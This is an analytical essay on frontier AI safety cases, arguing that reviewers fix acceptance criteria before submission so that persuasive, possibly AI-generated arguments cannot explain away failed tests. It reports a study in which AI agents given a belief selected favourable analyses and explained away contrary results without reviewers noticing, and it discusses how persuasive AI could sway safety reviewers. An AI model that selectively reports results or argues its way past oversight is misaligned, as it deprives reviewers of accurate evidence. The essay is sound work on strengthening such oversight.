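# Fixing acceptance criteria before a safety case is submitted, as a defense against persuasive arguments

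## What is a safety case, and how could a persuasive one mislead its reviewers?

A safety case is a document that sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. The company that wants to build or run the system (the applicant) writes it, and a regulator or other reviewer decides whether to accept it. Britain's nuclear industry introduced the first formal safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and the practice later spread to aircraft, railways, cars and health care. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written safety cases into their policies for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems.

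Before safety cases, regulators mostly prescribed design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow every rule without asking how its own system might fail. A safety case requires the company to answer that question. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), the starting assumption is that the system is unsafe unless a convincing argument shows otherwise.

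A safety case has four parts, which Buhl and colleagues illustrate with a sketch for a language model that anyone with a free online account could use. The *objective* is the condition that makes the system safe enough. In the sketch, the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million per year. The *argument* is the chain of claims leading to that objective. Here, the claim is that the model could not do such harm even if it tried, because it falls short of several "red lines", levels of dangerous capability that experts helped to set. The *evidence* includes the experts' findings, the results of capability tests, a report from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave, and a forecast of how far users could improve it after release. The *scope* states the conditions under which the safety case holds. The sketch assumes that an AI monitor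 flags misuse to staff, and the case no longer applies once the model has improved beyond a stated margin. A reviewer checks whether the evidence supports the claims and whether the claims together show that the objective is met. If so, the developer may release the model.

### Where the reviewer has to judge

No test measures a risk of one in ten million per year, so the developer has to argue from test scores to that number. The reviewer must therefore first decide which evidence counts. For example, specialists can disagree in good faith about whether exam questions about biology predict what a malicious user could do in a laboratory with the model's help.

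Deciding how much evidence is enough is no easier. Makers of cars and aircraft software can look up how much checking a given level of risk demands, but *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that frontier AI has no such standard. Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks, with seven components that all had to hold, and worked out what 95% confidence in the whole would require. If the components are independent, their probabilities multiply, so seven components at 95% each give about 70% overall (0.95⁷). To reach 95% overall, each component needs about 99.3%. They expect that level to be very hard to reach, and a full safety case has many more than seven components, so somebody has to decide whether the remaining doubt is tolerable.

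A safety case can also mislead reviewers in how it explains bad results. Suppose the model crosses a red line on one test out of twelve. The developer may reply that the questions had leaked into the training data, or that the testers used tools no ordinary user would have. Either reply might be true. But the developer wants approval, and the reviewer hears the explanation only after the score has come in. The reviewer also has no earlier statement of what would count as a failure to compare it with.

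### Confirmation bias in review

Safety engineers had a similar worry long before anyone proposed safety cases for AI. Confirmation bias is the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes, and a safety case invites it because its authors set out to show that the system is safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and the method's best-known critic, considers this bias one of the method's main problems, as *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recounts. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) cites research indicating that a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce.

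The bias can pass from author to reviewer. In a 2014 exchange on the System Safety Mailing List, Andrew Rae summarized Leveson's view that a regulator slips into the mindset of the people presenting the evidence instead of acting as their adversary. Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld, asked why, if the problem is so big, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs do not suffer from it "in spades". His question is fair, but there is little data to answer it. Buhl and colleagues report hardly any empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, dismiss some of the criticisms as resting on false premises but call the risk of confirmation bias credible.

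The standard cautionary example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called its safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that was full of errors and missed the key dangers. The review blamed a "culture of paper safety". MIT's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* quotes that phrase to describe workplaces where people write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to achieve it. The Nimrod safety case was careless rather than brilliantly argued, and it was accepted even without a persuasive machine behind it.

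Engineers' main protection is review. Every practitioner interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) relied on it, although some described its limits (a safety case is one type of assurance case). Manual review is labor-intensive, and *LLMs as Judges* (2025) cites warnings that it can become superficial and focus more on presentation than on the argument. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which proposes a stricter method, recommends a systematic search for "defeaters", reasons why the argument might fail. It also observes that outside reviewers are a good defense against the bias but usually get involved late.

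### How persuasive AI has become

If an applicant has an AI system that can argue better than the reviewers can check, the fear is that the system will persuade them, even without lying. Persuasion here means influencing the reviewers' decision by means that do not depend on whether the product is safe.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The average condition moved them 9.4 points relative to a control group. The researchers estimated a shift of 15.9 points for the best combination of model, training and instructions, and 26.5 points among people who had started out opposed.

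The models' persuasiveness seemed to come mostly from the volume of information they presented. They were most persuasive when instructed to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, but they also became less accurate as they did so. In the most persuasive conditions, 29.7% of the checkable claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The errors seem to be a by-product, since instructing one model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive.

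A follow-up with the same lead author, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared how persuasive AI and skilled people were. It reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours on paid time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

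| Persuader | Number of people | Shift in agreement, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters, after coaching with the AI | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI | – | about 13 points |

When the researchers held the AI to human message length and typing speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted version. Listeners were bad at noticing falsehood. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with the listener's sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Among people whom the team surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect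 had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That fading offers limited protection in a safety review, because a single decision can release a system before the effect wears off.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, reached a similar result with 19,145 participants and seven models. On an immigration question, chatbots raised support by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Their finding about the mechanism differs, however. Instructions to use facts made some models more persuasive and others less, with no overall gain.

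All of these participants were members of the public giving political opinions, which can't be marked right or wrong. A safety reviewer is a specialist with documents, time and a duty to be skeptical. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found large variation between studies, possibly because of differences in topic and interactivity, so nobody should assume the 13-point figure applies to regulators. Format may also matter, since in the 2025 experiments a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short written message from the same model. A safety case is a document, but review often involves conversation, and one practitioner in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* called open discussion between reviewers and authors the best way to gain confidence.

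Experiments on questions with right answers are a little closer to safety review. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students and online workers discuss problems in physics, probability and logic with an AI. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed an always-right model 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right model 38%. Safety reviewers mostly lack such feedback, because the accident that would expose a bad approval may come years later, or never.

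### Tests on experts

No published experiment appears to have put an AI-written safety case in front of professional safety reviewers. Several have tested experts in other fields.

In the randomized trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Doctors whose advice was sound scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly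 fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. The drop was smaller among very experienced readers, but still large, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Both experiments tested bad advice, and neither involved a system trying to win an argument. Experts also do not always follow an AI's advice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts judged an AI's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct assessments. They seldom changed their own ratings, whether the AI's assessment was correct or not, so the errors misled few of them even though more than half went unnoticed.

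The closest thing to a test of expert review is the experiment in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026). AI agents received a dataset, a research question, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and a short statement of belief on one side or the other. Nobody told them to cheat. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and chose one to report, and agents with opposite beliefs tended to reach opposite conclusions from the same data. The log files show agents explaining away results that conflicted with their beliefs. When both sides got nearly identical negative estimates, the anti-immigration agent recorded a finding, while the pro-immigration agent suspected a flaw in the comparison between countries and looked for another model.

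The researchers then sent summaries of 40 reports, each to three reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics, without revealing that an AI had done the work. For 31 of the 40 (78%), a majority of the reviewers found no major error. They may well have been right, since each analysis was defensible on its own, but they could not see the other 99 models. One run of this kind took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. An applicant could use the same method to search for the most favorable defensible reading of its safety tests, and a careful reviewer might find nothing wrong with that reading.

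### The proposal

Medical researchers faced a similar difficulty with clinical trials. A trial can measure many outcomes, called endpoints, and some can look good by chance. If a useless drug is tested on 20 independent endpoints, the probability that at least one passes the usual 5% test of significance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The remedy is preregistration, in which researchers record which endpoints they will measure and how they will analyze them before anyone knows the results. They name one as the primary endpoint, which determines whether the trial succeeds. In the trial with the Pakistani doctors, the primary endpoint was the score for diagnostic reasoning, and whether the doctor's top choice was correct was a secondary endpoint.

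Preregistration lets readers see when researchers change their minds, though it does not stop them from doing so. Chen and colleagues registered one way of pooling their results and later used another. In a footnote, they disclose the switch and report that the findings hold either way.

The proposal is to treat safety cases similarly. Before the applicant submits anything, someone would fix the acceptance criteria, meaning the evidence the safety case must contain and the results it must show, and make them hard to change afterward. No single founding paper sets out this idea, which combines the safety case from safety engineering with the clinical trial practice of committing to criteria in advance, in response to a worry about persuasive AI. If it works, an eloquent explanation of a failed test won't help the applicant, because the reviewer will already have settled what counts as failure.

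Miao and colleagues fixed in advance the exact quantity that every agent in their experiment had to estimate, but agents with opposite beliefs still reported different results because other choices in the analysis remained open. Criteria for a safety case leave choices open too. Somebody has to write them, decide whether the evidence meets them, and amend them when they turn out to be wrong, and a persuasive applicant could try to influence each of those decisions. It is therefore unclear whether fixing the criteria in advance removes the opportunity for persuasion or only moves it.

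## What exactly would be fixed before the safety case is submitted?

Suppose a company wants to release a chatbot and has to show that it almost never helps people build weapons. A reviewer could announce a year ahead that the limit is one failure in 1,000 requests, and still face arguments over what counts as a failure, whose tests to believe and what to do about an unclear result. Committing to criteria in advance, or pre-commitment, therefore has to settle more than the pass mark, and it has eight parts.

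| Part | Question | Answer in the chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What must the applicant show? | The chatbot gives usable help with fewer than 1 in 1,000 weapons requests |
| Admissible evidence | Whose results count? | Only those of an outside laboratory, on the version that the public will get |
| Test procedure | How do the testers produce the evidence? | They draw 2,995 requests at random from a secret pool, collect one answer to each and grade it with a written key |
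| Threshold | Which result meets the criterion? | No failures |
| Decision rule | What follows from the result? | The reviewer approves a pass and rejects anything else |
| Default | What if a result is ambiguous? | An answer on which the graders disagree counts as a failure |
| Power to amend | Who may change any of this? | A panel independent of the company, in writing |
| Lock | From when do these answers hold? | Before the laboratory runs its first test |

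*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) gives a nearly complete version of this list outside safety, in a protocol for auditing AI research agents (systems that run experiments and report improvements). Before the run, registration fixes the task, the model, its tools and budget, the rules for a valid result, the stopping procedure and the statistical analysis. The agent's final product is then frozen before anyone reveals its score. It passes the first stage only if the low end of the confidence interval for its improvement reaches a minimum useful gain, which is also registered in advance.

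The protocol also counts every audit that someone starts, finished or not, against a fixed allowance for error. A safety review needs the same precaution. A chatbot that fails exactly 1 request in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing the test in the table by luck. Repeating the test with new requests and not reporting the earlier attempts would raise that chance, just as measuring extra endpoints raises the chance that a useless drug appears to work.

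### Parts that are easy to leave open

The test procedure has to define what counts as one test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, takes an example from Anthropic's published description of its chatbot Claude 2. On 4 of 328 test prompts (1.2%), the model gave a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. But the model had answered each prompt five times, and users receive answers, so the rate that matters to them is the number of harmful answers out of 1,640, which Anthropic did not publish. Across nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. Without a definition, an applicant and a reviewer could agree on "below 1%" and discover afterward that one meant prompts and the other meant answers.

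Ambiguous results need a default because small studies easily produce them. If an experiment tests whether a model helps novices with a dangerous task but few people take part, the difference between those with the model and those without it may not reach statistical significance even when the model helps a good deal. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that researchers not treat "no significant difference" as a finding of safety. They should instead run an equivalence test, which succeeds only if the data show that the effect lies within bounds they set beforehand, and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. An inconclusive study then does not count as evidence of safety, in keeping with the starting assumption of a safety case.

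The threshold depends on a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur derives it from two quantities. *L* is how many times worse it would be to release an unsafe system than to delay a safe one, and *O* is the odds, before testing, that the system is unsafe. Release makes sense only if the test results bring those odds down to 1/*L* or lower, so the results must multiply the odds by at most 1/(*L* × *O*). If an unsafe release is 100 times worse than a delay and the starting odds are even, that limit is 1/100. It then takes 9,204 tests without a failure to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one half as high. The familiar 95% confidence level requires only 2,995. Both numbers are correct for their standards, so someone has to choose which standard to use.

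*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical method for certifying AI systems, argues that neither engineers nor companies that certify themselves can decide what failure rate is acceptable. It calls for public deliberation on the question, comparable to the expert consensus behind aviation's one-in-a-billion standard, and notes that no major jurisdiction has done this for high-risk AI.

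The criteria have to be fixed before the developer has results, which means well before submission, because developers test their models for months before they submit anything. If the reviewer fixes the criteria the day before the safety case arrives, the developer already knows its scores and can lobby for criteria that they meet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) avoids this problem in a study of p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives the desired result. After a pilot on 14 existing models, the researchers registered their datasets, exclusion rules and thresholds on March 25, 2026, and then applied them to six models released later. They could not have seen the results in advance, because those models did not exist yet. A safety reviewer could likewise fix the criteria for a developer's next model before training begins, but would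 have to write them without knowing what the model will be able to do.

### What three excused failures are worth

The figure of 2,995 comes from a short calculation. If a system fails each test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a system exactly at that limit must have at most a 5% chance of passing:

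0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

That rounds up to 2,995 tests, which is also Kaur's figure. A system that fails 2 times in 1,000, twice the limit, would pass about 0.25% of the time (0.998²⁹⁹⁵).

Now suppose that the chatbot fails three times and the company has an explanation for each failure. One request was badly worded, a grader was too harsh, and a software fault that engineers have since repaired caused the third. If the reviewer is willing to strike out up to *k* failures, the chance of passing becomes the chance of *k* failures or fewer:

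P(pass) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over *i* = 0 to *k*

For a true rate of 2 in 1,000 and *k* = 3, the four terms are 0.25%, 1.49%, 4.48% and 8.96%, which add up to about 15%. The table gives the chance of passing for three systems.

| Failures the reviewer will excuse | True rate 1 in 10,000 | True rate 1 in 1,000 | True rate 2 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 5% | 0.25% |
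| 1 | 96% | 20% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 42% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 99.97% | 65% | 15% |

Excusing up to three failures makes the system that is twice as bad as the limit about 60 times more likely to pass. The system exactly at the limit now passes 65% of the time, so the criterion provides 35% confidence instead of the stated 95%, even though the number of tests and the written threshold haven't changed. These are worst-case figures because they assume that the reviewer accepts each of the first three explanations. They also assume that every excused failure was real, although the grader is sometimes too harsh.

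A reviewer who rejects every argument that a failure was a fluke will also reject some good systems. The system in the 1 in 10,000 column is ten times better than it needs to be, and the strict test still rejects it 26% of the time. A reviewer who expects some flukes can allow for them beforehand. If the criterion permits three failures from the start, 95% confidence takes about 7,750 tests. The system at the limit then passes 5% of the time, the one twice as bad about 0.01%, and the very good one 99%. This reviewer runs about 4,750 extra tests to keep the 95% confidence that a reviewer loses when persuaded to excuse three failures after the strict test.

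All of this assumes that the tests are independent, which they rarely are. Test writers tend to write a few templates and vary the wording, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. In one of Kaur's examples, with 25 variants per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, 3.4 tests provide roughly as much information as one independent test. The 2,995 tests would then provide as much information as about 880 independent ones. Fixing the number of tests in advance would therefore achieve very little if the applicant could still choose how to construct them.

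Public test sets are also too small for this criterion. The largest of the eight that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. A model that fails 1 request in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of passing every test in AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful requests. But 299 tests are enough for a limit of 1 in 100, and seven of the eight sets have at least that many.

The method is impractical for very rare failures. A limit of 1 in 100,000 requires 299,572 clean tests, about three times the 100,000 that Kaur treats as the most anyone could feasibly run. For such cases, Kaur recommends admitting that clean results cannot certify the system and naming the other evidence that will be needed instead. This is a difficulty for the proposal because the catastrophes that worry people most may belong to this group, and other evidence, such as expert forecasts, is harder to reduce to a number.

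### Rules and standards

The legal distinction between rules and standards helps in judging whether a criterion is really fixed. According to Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), a rule gets its content before people act, and a standard gets it afterward. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because a driver learns what it meant on a particular road only when a court decides.

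A regulator can publish a standard years ahead, never change it, and still have committed to almost nothing if its wording is vague. For example, if a standard says "The applicant must provide adequate evidence that the safeguards are robust," the reviewer has to decide what "adequate" requires while reading the safety case, when the applicant's arguments can influence that decision.

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, uses a similar word when it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy from high-risk systems. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) shows how much that word leaves undecided. A developer who compares the system with a person doing the same job would have to choose between an average person and the best one. In some settings the system might only need to do almost as well as that person, and in others it would have to do far better.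 If there are several measures of accuracy, each may need its own threshold. An applicant could defend any of these choices after seeing the results.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and named underspecified acceptability criteria as one of three recurring shortcomings. Many studies claimed that a system was no worse than some baseline without establishing whether the baseline itself was safe, or how many failures would be too many. Many also did not state how independent, recent or reproducible the evidence had to be. Lee and colleagues therefore require anyone who uses their templates to declare thresholds and comparison systems. Yet they conclude in one of their own sample arguments that risk is "within tolerable bounds". In another, they claim that a system misclassifies no more often than a human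 baseline, at 95% confidence. A reviewer can check the misclassification rate, but what counts as "tolerable" is open to argument.

Even a carefully written threshold can leave room for judgment. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) considers an official who must decide whether to allow an AI system that might help a software developer attack critical infrastructure from inside. It suggests drawing the line at malicious code that can spread through a network undetected "with high probability" by "standard security solutions". That is much better than "dangerous", but two experts could still disagree about which products are standard and whether 80% is high.

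British nuclear regulation combines the two forms. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the level of risk alone does not determine whether a plant is acceptable, and the applicant can argue that it is. No argument is supposed to make a plant above the upper limit acceptable.

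Rules catch some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones, and someone has to decide what they require before any case comes up. Kaplow compares the cost of doing that work in advance with the cost of doing it afterward. On that comparison alone, rules look less attractive for frontier AI than for road traffic, because a regulator may see only a handful of safety cases a year and each may involve a new kind of system. The concern that a persuasive argument could sway the regulator is a separate reason to do the work early.

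Adding a number to a criterion makes only part of it a rule. In the chatbot example, "2,995 tests" and "no failures" leave no room for argument, but "usable help" does, and the company's explanations for its three failures depend on how that phrase is interpreted. A written grading key with worked examples would reduce the room for argument but not eliminate it, because some answer will always turn up that its authors did not imagine.

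### Binding the applicant and binding the reviewer

Preregistration, as researchers practice it, binds the developer. It exposes a developer that ran twenty tests and reported only the best one, but it doesn't stop a developer from reporting every result honestly and then persuading the reviewer to discount the bad ones. To prevent that, the reviewer has to commit in advance to which results will lead to rejection.

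Either commitment can be weak or strong. An agency that only announces its intention, such as in a notice on its website, would face some embarrassment if it abandoned it. An enforceable rule lets someone else, perhaps a court or a second agency, overturn a decision that broke it.

Most proposals to preregister AI evaluations ask the applicant to state publicly what it intends to do. The most detailed template, in Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), is for behavioral research, not safety cases. Researchers would register the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the rules for discarding answers, the main outcome and the decision rule. To show why, Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate toward it. Depending on the version, language models showed strong anchoring,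 none, or the reverse. Researchers may still depart from the registered plan if they disclose and justify the change. They may also register possible changes in advance, such as switching to harder questions if a pilot shows accuracy above 90%.

One objection is that a researcher can try hundreds of versions in private and register the one that worked. In response, Vaccaro would require researchers to report their pilot tests, including how many prompts and models they tried. Vaccaro concedes that a dishonest researcher can lie about this history, but filing a false record is riskier for the researcher than filing none. The objection is more serious for a safety case, because the developer can test its own model in private for as long as it likes. This is a good reason to have an outside laboratory run the deciding test with a secret pool of questions.

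Several proposals deal with safety evaluations directly:

- *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. Full credit requires them to state whether they registered that interpretation beforehand, in public or with a credible third party. The stated purpose is to prevent "goal-post shifting".
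- Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, drew up a checklist from 52 papers on evaluation practice. It has two lock points: developers of a test register its design before they build it, and register their analysis plan before they use it. But Evaluation Cards are a voluntary reporting format that works with fields left blank, and they leave commitments made before a run to separate registries.
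- Kaur wants developers to register the categories of harm, the failure rates they aim to detect, the sampling strategy and the decision criteria. The deadline Kaur sets is the decision to deploy, which is later than it should be, since a developer could meet it with the test results already in hand.
- *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests that national AI safety institutes run a secure registry, because the plan for a dangerous experiment may itself be dangerous to publish. Independent experts would review each plan before data collection begins.

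Gekker and colleagues come closer to binding the reviewer. They want everyone involved to agree on thresholds in the design phase so that these are "not debated during evaluation", and they ask that a threshold be convenient to measure, closely tied to the threat, and clear enough for experts to agree on whether a system has crossed it. In their infrastructure example, however, experts analyze the results and then make an informed decision about deployment. They can't dispute the threshold, but nothing obliges them to reject a system that has crossed it.

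Enforceable duties are rarer. The AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before putting them on the market. This legal duty to fix thresholds first falls on the applicant, however, and the thresholds need only be "appropriate" to the system's purpose, a standard that still requires judgment. The duty is also not yet in force. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives December 2, 2027 as the new starting date for the high-risk uses listed in the law's Annex III.

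The EU has a voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign it must compare a model's risks with defined tiers, including a safety margin, before they go ahead, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Each company makes this comparison itself, so it is both the applicant and the first reviewer. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the thresholds companies have set so far as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. None of these arrangements would require an outside reviewer to reject a safety case that missed its threshold but came with an excellent explanation.

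## Why would a reasonable reviewer give up the right to be convinced later?

A reviewer who commits to criteria in advance promises to disregard some arguments, and some of those arguments will be correct. If the company in the chatbot example has three sound explanations for its three failures, the reviewer will reject a safe product. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational person can never expect to do worse by looking at free information before making a decision, which seems to rule out committing in advance. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to earlier versions of the idea in a 1931 article by Hosiasson and a note that Frank Ramsey never published.

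### Why free information never hurts an ideal reasoner

Suppose 100 developers each submit a system for approval, and 30 of the systems are safe, but the reviewer can't tell which. Each correct decision counts for one point. Without further information, the best policy is to reject every system, which is correct 70 times. Now suppose there is a free test that 90% of the safe systems and 20% of the unsafe ones pass. Of the 41 systems that pass, 27 are safe, and of the 59 that fail, only 3 are. The reviewer should therefore approve the systems that pass and reject the rest, which gives 83 correct decisions.

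A worse test would help less, but it couldn't hurt, because the reviewer could ignore the result and reject everyone as before. Good's proof generalizes this point. Someone who looks first can pick the best action for each result separately, while someone who doesn't look has to pick one action for all of them:

Σ P(result) × max EU(action | result) ≥ max Σ P(result) × EU(action | result)

Both sums run over the possible results, and each maximum is over the available actions. EU is expected utility, the average payoff weighted by probability.

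The proof is valid, so anyone who refuses free information has to reject one of its assumptions. Ahmed and Salow list these in *Don't Look Now*. The person maximizes expected utility and updates by conditionalization, which means that when they learn a fact, they adopt the probabilities they previously held on the supposition that it was true. They know in advance that they will update this way. They give up nothing by looking, and looking does not change the facts that determine whether the decision turns out well.

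Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem can fail even for someone who reasons well. Imagine a clock without numerals whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. From a glance, you learn the hand's position to within one either way. Someone offers you two bets at 60 cents each, one that the hand is on an odd position and one that it is on an even position, and the winning bet pays $1. If you don't look, you sensibly decline both. If you look when the hand is at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three are even, so you bet on even and lose. You make the same kind of mistake wherever the hand points, so if you look, you are certain to lose 60 cents. Philosophers disagree about whether this correctly describes what you learn from a glance, but the example shows that the theorem depends on more than common sense.

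Ahmed and Salow recommend that you "make your act depend on the answer to a question" instead of "look before you leap". A reviewer who sets acceptance criteria does this by choosing a question, such as whether the chatbot fails any of 2,995 tests, and tying approval to the answer.

Good's theorem assumes that people update correctly on what they hear, and that their willingness to listen doesn't change the information they get. Both assumptions look doubtful in a safety review. Reviewers may foresee that they will update badly once a persuasive system starts explaining its results. The applicant also chooses what reviewers see, so knowing that they are willing to listen affects what evidence it produces.

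### Ulysses and the reviewer who expects to be fooled

In the *Odyssey*, the Sirens' song lures sailors onto the rocks. Ulysses wants to hear it, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1995) uses the story to test a principle he calls Reflection, which says that your present opinion about something must lie within the range of opinions you think you may hold later. A weather forecaster violates this principle if he says tonight that the chance of rain is 50%, although his own procedures guarantee that the figure he gives tomorrow morning will be below 20%. He can tell that something is wrong with his procedures before he sees whether it rains.

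For someone with exact probabilities, the principle implies that today's probability equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, so evidence that could raise it must also be able to lower it. Suppose a reviewer thinks today that a system has a 30% chance of being safe, but expects to put the chance above 90% after six weeks of discussion with the applicant's AI, whatever the system is like. Then either 30% is the wrong figure today, or the reviewer should not trust the opinion they will hold in six weeks.

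Ulysses seems to violate Reflection. He believes now that steering toward the rocks would be a disaster, and he expects to believe, while the Sirens sing, that it would bring peace and happiness. Van Fraassen's defense of the principle starts from a person's integrity. Suppose a scientist discovers that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism, and that her own diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. She should resolve to change her mind only for good reasons, and to discount any unusual sympathy for materialism that she notices, rather than simply predict that she will become a materialist. But if the deficiency would also destroy her ability to do that, her later opinions would no longer count as her own considered views, and Reflection would not apply to them. The same is true of Ulysses under the Sirens' spell, so he can ignore what he will think then.

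On this account, a reviewer who expects a persuasive safety case should first resolve to read it carefully, and binding the decision in advance is justified only if careful reading won't be enough. It may not be enough, because listeners in Hackenburg and colleagues' debate experiments were bad at noticing falsehoods, and people can't correct for being misled if they don't notice it. Professional reviewers may be better at noticing falsehoods than those listeners were.

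How well does a reviewer need to distinguish good explanations from bad ones? Suppose a system has failed its test and the applicant explains the failure. Let *t* be the share of such cases in which the explanation is true and the system is safe. The reviewer accepts true explanations with probability *a* and false ones with probability *b*, and *L* is again how many times worse an unsafe release is than a delay. Compared with rejecting every system that fails, listening has an average value of

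*t* × *a* − (1 − *t*) × *b* × *L*

This is positive only if *a*/*b* is greater than *L*(1 − *t*)/*t*. If half of the explanations are true and *L* is 100, as in Kaur's example, the reviewer must accept true explanations more than 100 times as often as false ones.

An ideal reasoner who fell short of that ratio would know it and stop accepting explanations, so Good's theorem would still hold. But a reviewer who falls short without noticing will find each explanation convincing at the time. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who received no feedback followed the always-right model only about 0.8 times as often as the always-wrong one. With that ratio and *L* at 100, listening would do more good than harm only if more than 99% of the explanations were true.

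Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' whole song without being able to act on it. A reviewer bound by criteria fixed in advance can likewise read the entire safety case, learn from it and use it to write better criteria for the next applicant.

### When a resolution becomes dogmatism

A reviewer who expects to be fooled could take the reasoning much further and refuse to consider any argument for safety. The philosopher Saul Kripke found an argument that appears to justify such refusals in general. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) sets out its steps, which run roughly as follows:

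1. If a statement is true, any evidence against it is misleading, because that evidence points to a false conclusion.
2. You know that a certain statement is true, so you know that any evidence against it is misleading.
3. Above all, you want to avoid losing a true belief or gaining a false one.
4. If you know that an action would lead to something you want above all to avoid, you should resolve now not to take it.
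5. So you should resolve now not to let any evidence against the statement influence you.

Each step looks reasonable, but the conclusion is that you should keep a closed mind about everything you know. Gilbert Harman, who published the best-known version of the paradox in 1973, replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Once you have seen the evidence, you may no longer know the statement, so you are no longer entitled to dismiss it. Kripke answered that his argument concerned a resolution made before you see the evidence, while you still know the statement, and he thought such a resolution is sometimes rational.

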